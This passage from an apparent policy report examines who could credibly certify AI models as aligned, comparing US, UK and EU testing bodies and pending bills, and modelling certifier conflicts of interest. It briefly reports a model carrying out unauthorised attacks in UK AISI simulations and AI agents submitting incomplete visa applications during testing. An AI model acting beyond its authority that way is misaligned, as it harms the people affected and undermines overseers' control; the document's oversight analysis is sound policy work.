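The danger to competition depends mostly on who has to be tested. By 2024 the most capable models cost more than $100 million to train, so a hypothetical $5 million review would have added at most 5% to that cost. The same review could ruin a small company that had spent $1 million adapting someone else's model. The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill introduced in July 2026, would set a company's duties partly by its revenue and resources. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, adds that companies using only other firms' AI tools would have the lightest duties.

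Developers abroad are a harder problem. If an American regulator refused a model, customers might turn to a foreign one. Some developers also publish a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. Anyone with suitable computers can then run a copy, and no regulator could recall every copy. An American regulator could still control what companies sell at home, and Congress could control what the government buys. One bill would bar Chinese models with published weights from government devices.

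Buyers might enforce a verdict where the regulator couldn't. The AI Now Institute points out that doctors and insurers provide a second check on bad drugs, because they can refuse to recommend or pay for them. PYMNTS's *White House AI Tests Could Become a New Trust Signal for Banks* (2026) suggests that banks and other regulated companies could soon treat federal tests of AI models as a seal of inspection. A bank that insisted on this seal would give foreign developers a reason to seek it. Criminals and hostile governments would not care about the seal, so the verdict would do more to help buyers choose a system than to stop dangerous systems from being built or used.

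### The bodies that test models now

The main American examiner is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small office in the Commerce Department. The Biden administration founded it in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, and the Trump administration renamed it in 2025. Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* reports that by May 2026 all five major American developers had agreed to let it test their models before release. CAISI announced that month that it had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models. Developers often give it versions with the safeguards reduced or removed, so its staff can see what a model can do without them. It mainly tests whether models can help with cyberattacks or with biological or chemical weapons, which is different from testing alignment.

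That week the *New York Times* reported that the White House was considering a more formal review. *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* (Hatheway, 2026) describes one option, in which the NSA, the national cyber director and the director of national intelligence would oversee the examination of new models. The government would not necessarily block a model that did badly.

An even weaker arrangement followed on 2 June, when President Trump signed an order that lets companies choose whether to give the government access to a frontier model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners. The order states that it does not authorise compulsory licensing. According to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*, officials completed the detailed framework in August. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported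 on 10 September that the White House had still not published it. A bank relying on the seal then would not have known what the government had tested.

In September, six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's new name for AI. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes the accord as a single page of voluntary commitments. Each company promised internal controls, a team to check them, an outside auditor, and a board committee to review the audits and make sure problems are fixed. The controls are supposed to track alignment, among other things. The accord has no formal enforcement mechanism, though Trump called it "morally binding".

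The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has no regulatory powers either, but it has more money and publishes more. European Union law goes furthest. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand information about general-purpose models, examine them itself, fine their developers and order a company to restrict or withdraw a model. But the Commission's role is to enforce the EU's AI Act, and it does not approve models in advance or certify that they are aligned.

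The table compares these bodies with the two House bills.

| Body or bill | Independence | Veto | Own access to evidence | Public reasons | Powers after release |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | Office of the Commerce Department | No | Yes, if the company agrees | Stopped publishing assessments in June 2026 | Can test, but not order changes |
| White House framework | Run by the administration | No | Up to 30 days, if the company agrees | Framework still unpublished in September 2026 | Unclear |
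| UK AISI | Government body | No | Yes, if the company agrees | Publishes some findings | Can test, but not order changes |
| European Commission | Public authority of the EU | Not before release | Can demand it | Must give reasons for formal decisions | Fines, restriction, withdrawal |
| September accord | Company's own auditor and board | Only the company's own | Whatever the company gives its auditor | Auditors report to the board | Board can order repairs |
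| FRONTIER Act (bill) | Private assessors licensed by the government | Only for imminent catastrophic risk | Compulsory outside review | Companies must publish information on their models | Suspension and penalties |
| American AI Security Act (bill) | NSA | Yes, unless the government misses its deadline | Compulsory | Unclear | New review after major changes |

California, New York and Illinois have passed safety laws for frontier developers, which the FRONTIER Act would replace with federal rules. Two California bills introduced in 2025 dealt with who examines AI developers. SB 813 proposed that private bodies chosen by the state certify developers, who would in return get some protection in lawsuits. AB 1405 proposed requiring AI auditors to register with the state. A company could have sold its model without the SB 813 certificate, so refusing one would have had less force than an FDA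 refusal.

The FRONTIER Act has moved slowly. Its Republican sponsor, Jay Obernolte, hoped for a committee hearing in November and a vote on a combined package in December. Democrats won majorities in the November elections, according to Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026), so the next Congress may have different priorities.

Even if the FRONTIER Act passed, the government would have much less power over AI than over drugs. The FDA can refuse to approve a drug because the company has not shown that it is safe. Under the act, the commerce secretary could suspend a company's work only if its actions posed an "imminent catastrophic risk". A draft bill that Anthropic has circulated would limit the government further. According to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*, there would have to be an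 imminent danger of more than 50 deaths or severe injuries, or of more than $1 billion in damage. The Commerce Department would then have to persuade a federal judge to order a suspension.

A high threshold makes sense for an emergency power, because officials could otherwise abuse it. But leaving a model on sale because nobody has proved it catastrophic is not the same as approving it. Kelsey could not have stopped thalidomide under such a rule, because she had no proof in 1960 that it was dangerous.

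### Who has the expertise, and who pays for it

Hatheway reports that private owners hold nearly 80% of the world's AI computing power, and that nearly 70% of new AI PhDs go into the private sector. An examiner who knows less than the developer may have to accept the developer's account of the tests. In the law article "AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem", Neel Guha and colleagues question whether licensing and auditing are technically and institutionally feasible.

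CAISI has about $15 million this year, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. AISI has almost six times as much money and more than three times the staff. When OpenAI released GPT-5.6 and Anthropic released Mythos and Fable, their safety documents listed several vulnerabilities found by AISI and none found by CAISI. The difference in findings may also reflect what each body chose to look for or was free to publish.

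The FDA's history offers some encouragement. The agency had only a handful of drug reviewers when the thalidomide application arrived. The AI Now Institute argues that the FDA's demands for evidence then built a field of expertise inside and outside government. But building that expertise took decades, and AI models change within months.

Hiring from the companies is faster, but it creates other problems. The FDA has a similar difficulty with its advisers. In April 2026 Collin Burns, who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, became head of CAISI. To take the post, he had moved across the country and given up his shares in Anthropic, which is the usual remedy for a conflict of interest. The White House still removed him after four days, partly because of its hostility to Anthropic.

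An examiner's source of income matters as much as its staff's past. The AI Now Institute objects even to drug companies paying fees to the FDA, a public agency, because the FDA has to account for its budget to the companies it reviews. Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI* reports that Anthropic's draft would let AI companies pay their evaluators directly, as long as the payment did not depend on the result. That condition would rule out a bonus for a favourable report, but every evaluator would know that the company could still hire a more lenient one the next year.

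The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse (IAIEC)* (2026) proposes a body to accredit and fund independent evaluators. If companies had to pay into a common fund and the clearinghouse assigned the evaluators, an evaluator would not lose business for being strict. The clearinghouse could work this way before Congress created a full regulator, but only if companies agreed to give up their choice of evaluator.

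*The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* (Council on Foreign Relations, 2026) suggests that the industry and the administration may settle on a body like FINRA, the private organisation that polices American stockbrokers under government supervision. Such a body could pay well enough to hire experts, but the industry would fund it, so the public would need to see the supervision working.

### How an examiner could earn a reputation

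The FDA won public trust in 1962 by holding back a drug that turned out to be very harmful. AI has had one visible refusal, but nobody gained a comparable reputation from it. In June 2026 the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, and Anthropic had to halt access to them on 12 June. The department lifted the controls on 30 June, and access returned the next day.

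Transformer describes the decision as the outcome of a struggle for influence among officials and business leaders close to the president. CAISI seems to have tested the model days before it went offline, but its results had little effect on the decision. The government was in a separate dispute with Anthropic. In March the Pentagon had declared the company a supply chain risk because it refused to loosen its model's limits on autonomous weapons. People who read about the halt could not tell whether the models were blocked because a careful examiner had found a serious danger or because the administration was angry with the company.

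A refusal would be more convincing if the examiner published the reasons before anyone knew whether they were right. The public could check Kelsey's judgment later because other countries had sold thalidomide. If a regulator kept an AI model off every market, the public would have no such comparison. The regulator could instead record what it expected the model to do and let outside researchers test the refused version in isolation.

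As with the FDA, the public would need to see a record of approvals, including the mistaken ones, and not just one correct refusal. Suppose, using invented figures, that 5% of the models a careful examiner approves cause a serious incident within a year, compared with 20% of those a careless one approves. If ten approved models each went a year without a serious incident, the odds that the examiner is careful would be about 5.6 times higher. With twenty, they would be about 31 times higher. CAISI has completed more than 40 evaluations, so an examiner could build a useful record within a few years if it published a verdict after each evaluation.

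The record would also depend on people hearing about the incidents. MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the 'Cop on the Beat'* (2026) describes a minor one that the public learned of only in the autumn. Between May and August, Anthropic's agents had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through the State Department's website during testing. Without compulsory incident reporting, an examiner could appear careful because companies had kept its mistakes quiet. Jay Clayton, who heads the administration's new Super Intelligence Force, is considering such a requirement, and his recommendations are due at the start of February 2027.

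Open hearings are harder to arrange for AI than for drugs. Some of CAISI's testing takes place in classified settings, and a public account of how a model helped design a weapon could help someone build it. A regulator also has to keep some alignment tests secret. But these are reasons to close only part of a hearing. Experts could still argue in public about whether and how often a model exceeds its authority, and whether the tests could have missed something. The regulator could publish the votes, the members' financial ties and, after a year or two, the tests it had stopped using. AISI showed that some of this is possible when it published how often GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised attacks in its simulations.

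### Whom Americans would believe

In a January 2022 poll that the AI Now Institute cites, 52% of Americans supported a regulator that would approve certain AI systems in advance, as the FDA does with drugs. The poll predates ChatGPT, and support for a hypothetical regulator does not show that people would believe a real one. In a Pew survey published in April 2025, about six in ten American adults had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively, and a similar share said the same of companies developing and using AI responsibly.

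These answers are compatible, since someone can want a regulator because she distrusts the companies and still expect the present government to do the job badly. Neither poll compares the bodies in the table, and both predate the incidents of 2026, so they can't show whom Americans would trust most to judge a model.

Polls on the FDA suggest that an AI regulator whose head the president could fire at will would probably lose one party's trust at each change of government. It might keep more trust if its scientists published their findings under their own names before its leaders made the decision. People would probably trust the scientists more than the leaders, and they could see when the two disagreed.

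In June, the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments of models. Congress could protect the office by writing its duties into law, but has not yet done so. One bill under discussion, the AI Security and Innovation Act, would do this and raise CAISI's funding to $20 million. The bill would make the office harder to abolish, but it would not require anyone to follow the office's findings.

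### A government that wants the answer to be yes

A government has far more to gain from a powerful AI system than from a blood pressure pill. It can use the system to find weaknesses in other countries' computers, plan military operations or watch its own citizens. According to *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), the Pentagon spent nearly $200 million in 2025 on bringing commercial AI into military and intelligence work. If a government had to certify a system it depended on, it could not find the system misaligned without admitting that its own operations were at risk.

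A government may also have its own idea of what alignment means. The Pentagon wanted fewer limits on autonomous weapons, and Anthropic refused. A military customer may see a model that declines an order as unreliable, while many citizens may trust the model partly because it declines. A certifier that answered to the Pentagon could therefore, in good faith, pass a model that those citizens would call dangerous. The problem is clearer in China, where 2023 rules require public AI services to uphold "core socialist values". Many of these services must undergo a government security assessment, and passing it partly means that the Communist Party finds the service acceptable.

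The American candidates have conflicts as well. The NSA has the security clearances and technical skill to examine models for dangerous cyber abilities, and Josh Gottheimer, a sponsor of the American AI Security Act, argues that outside testers cannot replace it. But the NSA also breaks into foreign computer systems, so models with those abilities are useful to it. The Commerce Department's mission is to promote economic growth. The task force under Clayton, the director of national intelligence, is supposed to keep America the world leader in AI. Clayton says that the public wants the government to be "the cop on the beat", but also that the government should avoid holding developers back.

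Money could make refusal even harder. According to *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts*, a Common Dreams opinion piece arguing for public licensing, Anthropic is preparing to sell more than $100 billion of shares and has committed at least $518 billion to computing infrastructure. It cannot cancel most of that commitment. The article relies on press reports about a draft prospectus. If the figures are right, a refusal could damage the savings of many voters as well as one company, and an elected government would take that into account.

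A certifier's interest can make all its approvals less credible even if it affects only some cases. In an invented example, a certifier normally approves 80% of aligned models and 10% of misaligned ones, so its approval multiplies the odds of alignment by eight. If the government wants half of all models for its own use and the certifier approves all of those, it then approves 90% of aligned models and 55% of misaligned ones, and its approval multiplies the odds by only about 1.6. If people knew which models the government wanted, they could ignore those approvals and rely on the rest. If military contracts were secret, they would have to discount every approval.

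An administration that dislikes a company could also refuse to approve its aligned model, or delay approval until the company gave way on something else. This risk is the best argument for the restrictions in Anthropic's draft bill, under which only a judge could suspend a model, though Anthropic would benefit from them.

### More than one certifier

One remedy is to have several certifiers with different interests. Suppose there are three, each of which approves 80% of aligned models and 10% of misaligned ones, and their errors are independent. The benefit depends on how many have to agree, and on whether one of them approves everything:

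| Rule | Aligned models approved | Misaligned models approved | Approval multiplies the odds of alignment by |
|---|---|---|---|
| One honest certifier | 80% | 10% | 8 |
| Two of three must approve, all honest | 90% | 2.8% | 32 |
| Two of three must approve, but one always does | 96% | 19% | 5 |
| All three must approve, but one always does | 64% | 1% | 64 |

A majority of three honest certifiers approves fewer misaligned models and rejects fewer aligned ones than a single certifier does. But if one of the three approves everything, the majority's verdict is weaker than a single honest certifier's. Requiring all three to approve solves this, but it rejects more than a third of the aligned models. It also lets any one certifier block every model, which would tempt a government that wanted to protect its own companies from foreign competition.

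If each certifier published its own verdict, no one would have to choose one rule for everyone. A hospital could require all three approvals, and a company that wanted help with advertising could accept one. People could also discount a verdict from a government that had a contract with the developer. Most users would not study the separate verdicts, but banks, insurers and reporters could do it for them, as doctors and insurers did after the disputed approval of aducanumab.

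As with repeated drug trials, the certifiers' errors would have to be at least partly independent. Each certifier would need its own access to the model and some tests it did not share. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* proposes placing independent examiners inside the companies, as the United States does with large banks and nuclear plants. They would see how a developer chose its tests and what happened to bad results. They might also come to think like their hosts, so rotating them regularly would make sense. Protecting employees who report wrongdoing, as *Certified Safe* proposes, would give examiners another source of information that the company did not control.

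Foreign institutes are the most practical second certifier, because one already exists. Britain's AISI tests American models and does not answer to the American government. It has conflicts of its own, since its chief technology officer also advises the British prime minister on AI, and its interim director used to work for Britain's communications intelligence agency. It also depends on American companies for access, which a company might withdraw after a harsh report. Threatening to do so would be less effective if several countries agreed to restrict models that their institutes could not examine.

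Dissent within a single certifier can provide some of the same benefits. An examiner who disagreed with an approval could publish the reasons, much as the FDA's statistical reviewer did with aducanumab. This would protect the public only if the law secured the examiner's job and right to publish. The White House removed CAISI's head within days and stopped CAISI's reports within months, but it could not stop AISI from publishing its findings on Astra.
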